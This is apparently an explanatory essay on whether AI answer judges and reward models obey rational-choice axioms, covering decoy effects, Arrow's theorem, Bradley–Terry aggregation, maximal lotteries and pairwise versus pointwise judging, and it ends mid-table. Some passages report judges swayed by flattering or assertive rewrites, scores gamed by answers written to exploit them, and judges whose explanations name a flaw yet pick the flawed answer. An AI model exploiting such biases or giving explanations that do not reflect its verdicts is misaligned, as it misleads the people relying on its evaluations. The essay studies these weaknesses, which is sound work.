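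JEV's shifts looked like the similarity effect in people, not the attraction effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the constant-ratio rule predicts a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original, and an exact substitute would have received half. So JEV violated the constant-ratio rule in a way that is roughly sensible for copies, but this does not justify its response to unrelated labels.

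Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost eliminated the effect of added labels, but accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower when they picked the label with the highest "yes" probability than when JEV compared the labels directly. Another model, Kev-4B, scores each label independently. It kept the odds nearly constant, but its accuracy on difficult texts fell from 74.7% with two labels to 57.8% with 255, while JEV's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. These results suggest that seeing the alternatives helps a model choose between them.

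If that also holds for judging answers, pointwise judging achieves independence by giving up useful information. Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Judges agree with people more when they compare two answers side by side, but they are also more easily swayed by length and tone, while pointwise scoring is more easily fooled by answers written to exploit it.

### Is independence the weakest axiom?

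Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on six axioms, using investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. For independence, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two. If $D$ is the resulting change in the log-odds between those two, the score is

$$\mathcal I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

which equals 1 if nothing changes. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. On transitivity, every model scored at least 0.86 out of 1.

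Buchanan and Foster call independence the weakest axiom, but 11 of the 12 models did worse on the axiom that required them to treat two identical portfolios alike. Most failed because they favoured a position on the list, so order invariance was the bigger problem.

A model can have a low independence score and still make the same choices. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift in log-odds of about 2.7, which would reduce a 95% preference to 55% but a 99.9% preference only to 98.5%. Gemma 4 had the sharpest preferences of the 12 models and Llama 3.1 8B the mildest, which probably explains part of the gap between their scores. Buchanan and Foster find that the models' preferences stay in a fairly stable order but vary in strength.

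Violation rates for different axioms are also hard to compare because random choice violates some axioms more often than others. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay had four small open-weight models recommend films. The models violated contraction consistency in 37–65% of tests and independence in 30–59%, but transitivity in only 5–13%. A model that picked at random would violate contraction consistency half the time when a menu shrank from three films to two, but would violate transitivity, by forming a cycle, in only a quarter of triples. A fair comparison would measure each rate against its own chance level.

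A model's full ranking can also change when an option is removed. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rank the four options in each of 1,140 exam questions, then removed one option and asked again. On a scale where 1 means the order of the remaining options didn't change, scores were about 0.65 to 0.81 when a wrong option was removed and 0.50 to 0.66 when the correct answer was removed. We should expect some of this instability, because a question with one correct answer often gives no reason to rank one wrong answer above another.

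### Judges of AI answers

Of these experiments, only a second test by Bakshi and colleagues used judges comparing AI answers. Eight models answered 200 Chatbot Arena prompts, and four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, picked the best answer from menus of two or three. Some menus held an answer, its "sibling" from another version or size of the same model, and an outsider's answer. Comparison menus replaced the sibling with an unrelated answer of similar strength. Under the constant-ratio rule, the odds of picking the outsider's answer over the first answer are the same on both menus.

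On average, the sibling raised the outsider's odds by about 10% (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16). An exact copy that took votes only from its twin would have doubled those odds. The effect is real but small, as expected if siblings are far from exact copies. However, when the siblings were two sizes of a model, Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give the larger one votes that would otherwise have gone to the outsider.

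These figures pool the votes from all the prompts, which alone can create the effect. Suppose the judge follows the constant-ratio rule on every prompt. On half the prompts, two siblings have weights of 4 each and the outsider has a weight of 1, while on the other half the siblings have weights of 1 each and the outsider has a weight of 4. If only one sibling is on the menu, it and the outsider each win half the votes overall. With both siblings present, the outsider wins 39% and each sibling 31%, so the outsider's odds against the first sibling rise from 1 to about 1.27.

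Something like this seems to have happened, since siblings tended to be strong on the same prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared menus within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, which is compatible with no effect. The shift remained clear for two of the four judges, at 0.12 each. A judge could therefore follow the constant-ratio rule on each request while its totals violate it, and a leaderboard would show only the totals.

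There is little evidence on whether the other answers shown affect how people judge AI answers. Bakshi and colleagues analysed a data set in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. They found a clear shift towards the model outside the pair for only one pair of sibling models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Which condition to keep

A judge that selects the best answer by a fixed standard should satisfy contraction consistency. Systems with many drafts often discard the weaker ones in stages, and this condition ensures that removing a rejected draft won't change the winner. If the judge always picks a single winner, it also prevents anyone from using a decoy to change which of the other drafts wins, because an added draft either wins itself or makes no difference.

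For a judge whose verdicts vary, regularity gives similar protection, because adding a decoy can't raise its target's chance of winning. But regularity alone doesn't stop copies from changing which answer is most likely to win, as in the example of the two brief answers. A system that needs one winner should therefore remove near-duplicates first or have the judge compare answers in pairs.

An added answer may contain information about the others. If C includes a warning that A gives a dangerous oven temperature, C is relevant to A, and the judge should think less of A. A judge that already knew the right temperature would have marked A down from the start, so this is a reason to want better-informed judges rather than to drop the axiom. But more information wouldn't change the choice of the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, so the menu may matter for its own sake in cases like that.

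A judge that forecasts human choices must account for any effect decoys have on readers, just as it must account for readers' position bias. Its forecast should depend on the menu those readers will see, even if the judge sees different drafts.

An ideal judge has much less reason to satisfy the constant-ratio rule. The rule is reasonable when the answers are distinct and a preference for one is little evidence of a preference for another. It suits best-of-$n$ menus poorly, because one model wrote all the drafts for the same prompt and many will be near-copies. For these menus, a better requirement is that adding a copy should split the original's share between the two and leave the rival answers' shares unchanged. JEV nearly met this requirement for the rival label, though it didn't treat the paraphrase as fully equal to the original.

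A developer could also group similar answers in the model that turns choices into scores. The nested logit, a standard model in economics, does this by making answers in the same group compete mainly with each other. But the groupings have to be estimated from menus like the ones the judge will face. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the strength of the grouping from pairs of answers and applied it to menus of three, the nested logit predicted the choices of three of their four judges worse than the constant-ratio rule did.

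## When one judge stands for many people

Developers train many preference judges on comparisons from a large number of people, who often disagree. The trained judge still gives one verdict on each pair, so the training method has to settle the disagreements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward learning is therefore a way of aggregating preferences, much like a voting rule. Treating the minority's labels as errors is reasonable if annotators disagree because some of them misread a fact. But if they want different things from an answer, the training method determines whose wishes count.

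Axioms that suit one person may not suit a judge that stands for many people. For example, majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is transitive, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his requirements:

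- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence*: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

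No rule for a finite group satisfies all five. One proof looks for ever smaller groups that always get their way. Call a group decisive if the result follows it on every pair its members agree about. By weak Pareto, everyone together is decisive. Now split any decisive group of two or more people into two parts, and suppose people rank three answers like this:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the decisive group | A-B-C |
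| Second part of the decisive group | B-C-A |
| Everyone else | C-A-B |

The whole decisive group prefers B to C, so the result ranks B above C. If the result also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, C ranks at least as high as A, so by transitivity B ranks above A, and the second part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. By independence, whichever part prevailed would prevail on its pair again, however people ranked the third answer.

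If a smaller group within a decisive one can impose its ranking of one pair of options against everyone else, it can do so for every pair. Suppose it can impose A over B. Let its members rank A-B-C, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. The result has A above B because the group prevails, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it has A above C, however the others order those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the smaller group is decisive too. Splitting it repeatedly eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

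Judges learn from a sample of people and questions, whereas Arrow's setting has no sampling. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves similar impossibility results for rules that use only such a sample, and traces the conflict to a cyclic structure in the set of outcomes a rule may return.

### Which premise to give up

Unrestricted domain is the easiest premise to give up if people's preferences follow a pattern. Suppose the three bread answers differed only in length and each reader preferred answers closer to their own ideal length. Nobody would then rank the middle answer last, and with an odd number of readers, majority voting would give a transitive ranking. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that Condorcet's example cannot fit this pattern, because each option is last for one of the three voters and so no option can be the middle one. Most real answers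 differ in more ways than length, so a developer can't count on such a pattern.

Majority voting on each pair gives up social ordering, because it can return a cycle, but keeps the other four premises. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking always return an ordering but give up independence. A judge that follows one person's standard gives up non-dictatorship, and so does a personalised judge, because each user is the dictator of their own judge. Few people would choose to give up weak Pareto, but reward models can violate it without anyone intending it.

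Another option is to collect more than rankings. If annotators said how much better one answer was, the judge could average their ratings, but only by assuming that one person's "much better" means the same as another's. Comparisons alone can provide some information about how strongly people prefer an answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a 50–50 split looks the same whether everyone is indifferent or two camps strongly disagree. Two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

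### How Bradley–Terry training settles disagreements

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model violates independence. Halpern and colleagues show that if every answer can have any reward and there is plenty of data, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random rival from the pool. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the two rankings match.

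The five readers in the previous section are an example. Three ranked the bread answers A-B-C and two ranked them B-C-A. B won on points, but without C, A would win by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, reproduced this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours by people with preferences in the same proportions. After reward training, the model almost always named the compromise colour instead of the majority's favourite. When the researchers left out the third colour, it named the favourite.

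This isn't clearly a mistake, because two of the five readers rank A last and nobody ranks B last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly the two readers dislike A, which their rankings don't show.

Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training get a different rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and puts A first in this example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reward learning also respects majorities when one person labels each pair. But the majority on each pair is then just that one person, so the result doesn't guarantee anything about people the developer didn't ask.

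### When a reward model overrules everyone

In practice, a reward model can't give every answer its own free score, because it also has to score answers it has never seen. It computes the reward from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the features. They assume that each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum, with personal weights, and they test two conditions:

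- *Pareto optimality*: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the learned reward does produce it.

Bradley–Terry training can fail both. In an example that uses the same idea as their proof, three of four annotators count a point of clarity twice as much as a point of detail. The fourth ignores clarity and wants as little detail as possible.

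| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Three annotators' ranking | Fourth annotator's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 90 | 1st | 4th |
| X | 50 | 90 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 9 | 51 | 3rd | 1st |
| Z | 10 | 50 | 4th | 2nd |

All four annotators prefer Y to Z. But if each annotator compares every pair, the best-fitting linear reward gives a point of detail about 1.4 times the weight of a point of clarity, so Z scores higher than Y. This reward also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking, W-X-Y-Z, although a linear reward with weights of 1 and 2 would have produced it.

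This happens because Y and Z are so alike that any moderate weights give them nearly equal rewards, and putting them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit. Comparisons between very different answers determine the weights. Those comparisons show that three in four people prefer W to X and X to Z, but not that these people care more about clarity than detail.

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a wide class of training losses besides Bradley–Terry's. Training only on each pair's majority verdict restores majority consistency. But no rule that uses only majority verdicts and returns a linear reward can always respect unanimous preferences.

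Their own rule, "leximax Copeland subject to PO", fills the ranking from the top and considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that such a reward can put first, it chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. It fills each later place in the same way. In the example, it returns W-X-Y-Z. The rule satisfies both conditions and also guarantees first place to any answer that a majority ranks first. But it depends on the assumption that every annotator uses a weighted sum. Ge and colleagues offer it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing training.

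### Enforcing the conditions

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width.

They also make the failure more relevant to judges by treating principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. Verdicts under three principles will often be unanimous, which is rare among hundreds of annotators. A judge trained on the verdicts under each principle could then prefer an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

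They propose changing the data so that the compared answers differ in every direction equally often, and rescaling every difference to the same length. Linear rewards then respect unanimity. In the example above, rescaling alone would put Y back above Z, because the small difference between Y and Z would count as much as the large ones. In general, both conditions matter, and even together they don't guarantee majority consistency. Real comparisons are also unlikely to cover every direction evenly.

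Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead measure how much a linear reward must be corrected to satisfy the conditions. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and find the smallest total that works. If the majority verdicts form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle, but it never drops a unanimous verdict. A new answer has no correction, so a deployed judge can score it using only the linear part. A second version of the method therefore penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

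They tested this on statements that a language model had written for groups of people discussing public questions. Five people ranked four statements on each question. On 500 questions at a time, the linear part of the second version contradicted 1.4% of the majority and unanimous preferences it was meant to respect, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry reward. For unanimous preferences alone, the rates were 0.4% and 2.2%. Both methods were fitted to these same preferences, so the rates don't show how either would do on new answers.

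### Lotteries over answers

Dropping verdicts to break a cycle hides that the cycle existed. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume that each annotator's ranking is a random draw from a version of Luce's model. They prove that some cycle then becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even if the answers aren't evenly matched. With three annotators and $n$ answers, the chance that one answer beats all the others is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

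These results probably overstate the problem for a best-of-$n$ menu. They assume that even the worst answer has some fixed minimum chance of outranking the best, which isn't true of hopeless drafts. They also count cycles among the worst answers, which don't affect which answer a system sends.

*Maximal lotteries* accept cycles and return a probability for each answer. Let $M(y,y')=P(y,y')-P(y',y)$ be the majority margin, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

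$$\sum_{y,y'}p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y')\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other lottery } q.$$

If one answer is drawn from $p$ and another from any rival lottery, people will on average prefer the answer from $p$ at least as often as the one from the rival.

Suppose 30% of readers rank three answers A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A and 30% rank them C-A-B. A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 40%, B with 40% and C with 20%. A Bradley–Terry reward would put B first, and a language model that fully maximised that reward would always give answer B, even though 60% of readers prefer A to B.

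*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed a training method that leads to such lotteries. A preference model estimates how likely a random annotator is to prefer one answer to another. Two language models then play a game in which each is rewarded for writing the answer that people would prefer. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing how it writes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the trained model only approximates the lottery.

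When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated a population with cyclic majorities, a model trained with a related method named each of the three colours about a third of the time. Reward training produced a model that always named one colour, chosen arbitrarily. With the five-person preferences, the lottery-style method chose the majority's favourite whether or not the third colour was included.

Another argument concerns welfare, meaning people's average satisfaction. Comparisons don't show how satisfied anyone is, so any method can choose a worse answer than the best available. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on this loss when annotators choose by a Bradley–Terry model in which $\eta$ measures how sharply their choices follow their satisfaction. For large $\eta$, the best achievable average can be up to about $\eta/2$ times the average under Nash learning. For ordinary reward learning,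 the worst-case factor is at least about $\eta$. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor below about $\eta/2$.

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it preserves them only when no answer beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there is no third answer, the maximal lottery always picks A, so the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. The same would happen with a reward model.

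### Independence of clones

Some rules give up Arrow's independence, so a weaker condition that still blocks the worst effects of added answers is useful. One candidate is *independence of clones*, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) credits to a 1987 paper by Nicolaus Tideman. The answers in a set are clones if no voter ranks an answer from outside the set between them. Adding or removing a clone must not change whether an answer outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins. Under this condition, "cat" and "feline" together should do as well against "dog" as "cat" does alone.

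The Borda rule fails this test. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) discusses an election in which 62 voters prefer A to B and 38 prefer B to A. If we add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original, and give two points for first place and one for second, A gets 124 points and B gets 138, so B wins. Training on pairs doesn't prevent this, because B still gets credit for easily beating its weaker copy.

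Some rules satisfy independence of clones and still return a ranking. One is ranked pairs, which accepts majority verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. In the 30-40-30 example, it accepts B over C and C over A, skips A over B, and returns B-C-A. Maximal lotteries also handle exact clones correctly.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that the guarantees ranked pairs and similar rules give for exact copies generally don't extend to near-copies, and Halpern and colleagues say the same of maximal lotteries. For reward models, they describe a correction that gives each answer less weight the more answers there are like it, so that ten paraphrases count about as much as one answer. The developer has to decide how to measure similarity. The correction also assumes that people split almost evenly between nearly identical answers,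 which would not hold if one were a copy of the other with a typo corrected.

### One public standard or many

A single ranking is a sensible goal when annotators disagree about a fact, and a cycle in their majority preferences is then a reason to collect better evidence. But if they disagree about tone or length, a single ranking can impose a narrow majority's preference on everyone every time, and the scores alone don't show how close the vote was.

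A lottery reveals some of that disagreement but makes the verdict depend partly on chance. This does little harm when a system must choose one of several good drafts to send. It is much harder to defend when a judge grades students or ranks companies' products, because two equal candidates could get different results. A leaderboard could avoid the problem by publishing the lottery's probabilities instead of drawing from it.

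Personalised judges give each user consistent verdicts that suit them, but they leave no common scale for comparing models. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

They describe a compromise in which a developer trains several reward models, each with its own transitive ranking. The share of models that rank one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. The panel's votes can then show that 60% prefer A to B, and a system that must give one answer can apply a published rule to those votes. The rule would still have to break any cycles, but users could see how it did so and object.

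## Which breaches express a value?

Some people break an axiom for a reason they would defend. A dinner guest who always declines the last apple out of politeness, but would take one if there were more, breaks contraction consistency. The economist Amartya Sen gives this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), where he argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

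### Manners and information

In Sen's version, the guest can take nothing ($x$) or the only apple in the basket ($y$), and she takes nothing. If the basket holds a second apple ($z$), she takes $y$. Her choices are

$$C(\{x,y\})=\{x\},\qquad C(\{x,y,z\})=\{y\}.$$

Removing $z$ changes her choice from $y$ to $x$, even though she doesn't pick $z$ from the larger menu. Contraction consistency rules this out. Her reason is that without $z$, $y$ is the last apple, and taking it would leave the others without one.

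Bossert and Suzumura (2008) retell a second case of Sen's in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. Someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's home than stay in. But if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays in. Again, a rejected option changes the choice between the other two, but this time by revealing something about the host. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu. Someone who already knew about the cocaine would have stayed in either way, so better information would remove this violation, though not the dinner guest's. A judge can also learn from a menu, as when one answer about bread contains a warning that another gives a dangerous oven temperature.

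Manners can also produce a cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes another of Sen's examples, in which a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen adds that preferences can depend on who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it. Such reasons seldom apply to a judge, because it takes nothing for itself. A judge that picked the second-best answer out of modesty would be wrong. These reasons apply only when the judge is choosing on behalf of someone else, such as a user who asks what to order at a business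 dinner.

Sen also argues in that paper that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. A forced choice is therefore weak evidence of a preference, and this also applies when a judge's prompt does not allow ties.

### Were the options misdescribed?

A common reply to Sen is that the guest breaks no axiom, because "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. She prefers one of two apples to nothing, and nothing to the last apple, which is a transitive ranking. Removing the second apple shortens the menu and also replaces "one of two apples" with "the last apple".

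Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and describe the norm separately. For each menu $S$, let $A(S)$ be the options that the norm permits. The guest's choices then count as rational if there is a preference relation $R$ such that

$$x\in C(S)\iff x\in A(S)\ \text{ and }\ x\,R\,y\ \text{ for every } y\in A(S).$$

The guest chooses the best of the options that the norm permits. The norm forbids taking the only apple, so she can leave it and still prefer an apple to nothing.

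Both repairs can excuse anything. Mamou reconstructs an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), in which Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice denies that this is a cycle. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, he explains, so it is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. With four options instead of three, his preferences form a ranking:

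1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

Anyone with cyclic preferences could make the same move, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. It also affects Bossert and Suzumura's method, because a "norm" could forbid everything on each menu except what the person chose. They offer the method as a way to represent norms and don't endorse every norm it can represent.

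Position bias could disappear in the same way. If "answer A in the first slot" and "answer A in the second slot" count as different options, a judge that always picks the first slot has a transitive ranking that places everything in the first slot above everything in the second.

Broome suggests two ways to limit redescription. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes when nothing about their difference justifies a preference. Either way, Maurice's preferences are rational only if it is rational to care about looking like a coward.

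This limit is controversial because it means that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other preferences. Followers of David Hume deny this and hold that rationality requires only consistency. James Dreier, who defends them, proposes asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying home after turning down Rome. If he would choose home, he does care which trip he turned down. Mamou objects that someone with as good a reason as Maurice's could fail this test. She might have the same cycle because turning down a quiet week at home would make her homesick in Rome, and still prefer mountaineering to staying home, whichever trip she had turned down.

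Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the options are described with everything relevant to the chooser, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also warns that redescription can save the axioms by making them vacuous.

The developer of a judge can avoid much of this dispute because the judge has a specific purpose. The developer only has to decide which differences between answers could be reasons to prefer one for that purpose, not what it is rational for people to care about in general. A difference doesn't become such a reason just because the judge is sensitive to it.

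### Relevant and irrelevant context

This gives a rule for context. Let $c$ be the circumstances that matter to the task, such as the user's need, purpose and expertise. Let $d$ be the details of the display, such as the slots, the labels "A" and "B", and the exact wording of the judge's instructions. An ideal judge satisfies

$$P(a\mid M,c,d)=P(a\mid M,c,d')$$

for every menu $M$, every answer $a$ on it and any two displays $d$ and $d'$. Changing $c$ may change the verdict as much as the task requires.

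A baker with a loaf already in the oven needs a brief answer about dense bread, while a student at a baking school may need a thorough one. A judge that prefers the brief answer (A) to the thorough one (B) for the baker, and B to A for the student, does not contradict itself. It also has no cycle if it prefers A to B for the baker, B to a third answer (C) for the student, and C to A for someone using an unusual flour. A test of transitivity therefore has to keep the user and the purpose fixed across all three comparisons.

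If a developer rewords the instruction "choose the more helpful answer" without changing its meaning, the verdict should stay the same. But rewording an answer can make it clearer, and the judge often has to assess clarity, so the verdict may reasonably change. A paraphrase belongs in $d$ only if it preserves everything that matters for the task.

Models have trouble telling which facts about a user should count. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) contains 403 scenarios in which something a user said earlier still applies, carries over to a related task or no longer applies. In one, a user first insists on online-only options and later says a mix of online and in-person is fine. A response that still offers only online options relies on a preference the user did state but has since changed. Each scenario has one appropriate response and one with a planted error, and the judge must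 classify a response as using the history properly, too little or too much.

On a sample judged by both people and models, people recognised 94.4% of the responses that made too little use of the history, compared with 63.9% for the best model reported. The models labelled 26.6% of these responses with the opposite error, too much use of the history. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so the main difficulty was deciding what the information meant for the response. Judges also differed in how readily they flagged responses. Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of the planted errors but also wrongly flagged 24.6% of the appropriate responses, while Qwen3-32B recognised 32.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%.

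A judge can therefore pass every test of order invariance and still fail to respond to the user. Testing for both requires one set of cases where only the display changes and another where a change in a relevant fact about the user changes the right verdict.

### When the comparison changes the verdict

The effects of comparison are harder to classify. A judge that sees A next to B may notice things about A that it would otherwise have missed, and this could either improve or distort its judgment.

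In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19 on average. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more, $24 against $20 on average. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number, whereas anyone can recognise a torn cover.

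Here the joint evaluation seems better, since a dictionary's entries matter more than its cover. In a later experiment by Hsee, the separate evaluations were clearly mistaken. People who saw only one set of dishes offered about $33 for 24 intact pieces, but only about $23 for those same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one.

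But Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much a small difference will matter once they have only one of them. This is a serious concern for judges of AI answers, because users usually read only one answer. Someone who read only the winning answer might never have thought about the difference in tone that decided a close comparison.

Experiments on model judges support both sides. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They rewrote the answer in each pair that the judge liked less, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual content. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately. To find out how much of the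 35% is ordinary instability, one would also have to rewrite the answers neutrally and count how often the judge switched.

When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, the same judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairwise comparisons. In most comparisons, they must have picked a winner based on something other than the formatting they were told to assess.

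Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the answers. They used one set of ordinary chatbot answers and one adversarial set, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The figures show how often two of their judges agreed with people:

| Judge | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise |
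|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison helped both judges on ordinary answers. On adversarial answers, it badly misled GPT-3.5 but hardly affected GPT-4o, so a stronger judge may be able to compare answers without being misled by their polish.

Landesberg reports that on his 7,000 matched pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels 80.6% of the time when it compared the answers directly and 60.5% when it scored them separately, with ties counting as half. Most of that gap comes from ties, and excluding them, the figures were 81.1% and 75.2%. But direct comparison could often detect differences that the tied scores missed. When the scores were tied and the reference labels were not, it nearly always produced a winner, and that winner was right 78.5% of the time.

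The advantage did not hold for every kind of selection. In a stricter test, Landesberg compared every pair of four drafts and tracked the computation used. Pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A pointwise judge with a coarse scale misses small differences of every kind, so it ignores an assertive tone but also overlooks a missing step. A pairwise judge notices both more often. Evidence from judges of recorded speech suggests that coarse scores can hide a bias without removing it. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), making recordings louder did not change one judge's average score, but the same judge preferred the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons.

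Comparison is therefore useful when it reveals something that matters to the user, such as the number of entries in a dictionary or an omission in an answer. Being more assertive than A is no better a reason to prefer B than its position. Jeong and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps some of the advantages of both separate assessment and comparison. The judge first assesses each answer separately in writing, then compares the answers using both assessments. On the adversarial set, this raised GPT-3.5's score from 36.1% to 54.2% and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged, at 86.2%. It made little difference to either model on ordinary answers.

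### Three tests

When a judge breaks an axiom, three questions help to show whether it has a value or is making an error. The first is whether the pattern persists when the question is repeated and reworded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict. He then reworded the judge's instructions for 10 of the questions without changing their meaning, and the most common verdict changed in 25% of cases. Each of those majorities came from only 20 verdicts, so noise explains some of the changes. A pattern that disappears when the question is reworded probably never reflected a value. But a pattern that persists is only weak evidence of one, since many biases are stable too.

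The second question is whether anyone can state the pattern as a reason relevant to the task. A real reason also lets us predict other choices. If the dinner guest leaves the last apple out of good manners, she should take it when everyone else has gone home. If she still leaves it, manners don't explain her choice. A developer can test a judge the same way by writing down the supposed reason and predicting the judge's verdicts on new cases, including some where the reason doesn't apply.

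The judge's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a good reason in the explanation may not be what produced the verdict. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong pairwise verdicts that the judge gave after listing each answer's strengths and weaknesses. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

The third question is whether the chooser keeps the pattern after seeing the conflict. Leonard Savage, whose bicycle example appeared earlier, thought that reasonable people would correct their violations of his axioms once they understood them. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this for his independence axiom, under which a result that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. A standard version of the problem, which the economist Maurice Allais devised, uses a lottery with 100 tickets:

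| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
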